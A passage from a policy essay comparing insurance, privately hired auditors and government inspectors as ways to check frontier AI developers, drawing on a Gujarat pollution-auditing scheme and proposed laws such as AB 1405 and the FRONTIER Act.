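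| Required cover | Premium saved by waiting | Net cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | None: it breaks even |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Waiting gains $500 million |

An insurer with a $10 billion limit also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion. And it has to guess the 1%, as the internal safety bodies do. An insurer that charges far too little to cover a disaster that has never happened can make money for years and win customers from more careful competitors.

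Insurers seem wary. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers want to exclude ordinary AI losses, they are unlikely to be eager to cover catastrophes. A government could pay for losses above a certain limit, but taxpayers would then bear the most important part of the risk, and someone would have to inspect the developers on their behalf.

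Insurance works better for smaller, more frequent losses, because insurers can learn from the claims. Some of the safeguards that prevent these losses would also reduce the larger risks.

### The case against state inspectors

Using government inspectors avoids the problem of companies choosing their own auditors, since a company cannot dismiss an inspector for being strict. But Ball argues against a single central regulator on both practical and political grounds. He thinks traditional regulation would adapt too slowly to AI.

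California's timetable supports his point about speed. The state has almost 16 months to write criteria for choosing auditors and more than two years to open a registry, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber capability in about seven months. But private auditing isn't ready either, as the two infeasible assurance levels show. A company that wants an auditor who can detect deception will have to wait, no matter who employs the auditor.

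Political pressure may be the more serious objection. Officials answer to politicians, who may want a domestic company to win the AI race or may want to punish one that has criticized them. The federal Super Intelligence Force, for example, is to study the risks of AI while coordinating the government's effort to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An official with both tasks has the same kind of conflict of interest found in AI companies, since a finding that a leading model is unsafe would work against the second task.

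Governments can also keep inspection reports secret. Officials would have good reason to classify parts of a report on how well a model finds weaknesses in power stations, because attackers could use it, but they could also classify parts just because they are embarrassing. Private audits are not necessarily more open. Under AB 1405 the report goes to the company, and under the White House Accord it goes to the company's directors. A law could require any inspector, public or private, to publish a summary with the dangerous details removed.

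These objections apply much less to a government that only chooses the inspectors than to one that carries out every inspection itself. In Gujarat, private firms took the measurements, engineering colleges rechecked them, and the state regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The regulator needed little technical skill of its own because the new system gave it reports it could trust.

An AI version could charge every large developer a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and have a public body assign them at random from a list of qualified firms. A government institute with technical staff could recheck some of their work. This would cost more than letting developers hire whomever they like, and there would be few qualified firms to draw from. It would also need an agency that could act on a bad report, because otherwise developers would have little reason to change. The FRONTIER Act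 would at least send verifiers' reports to federal overseers, but developers would still choose and pay the verifiers.
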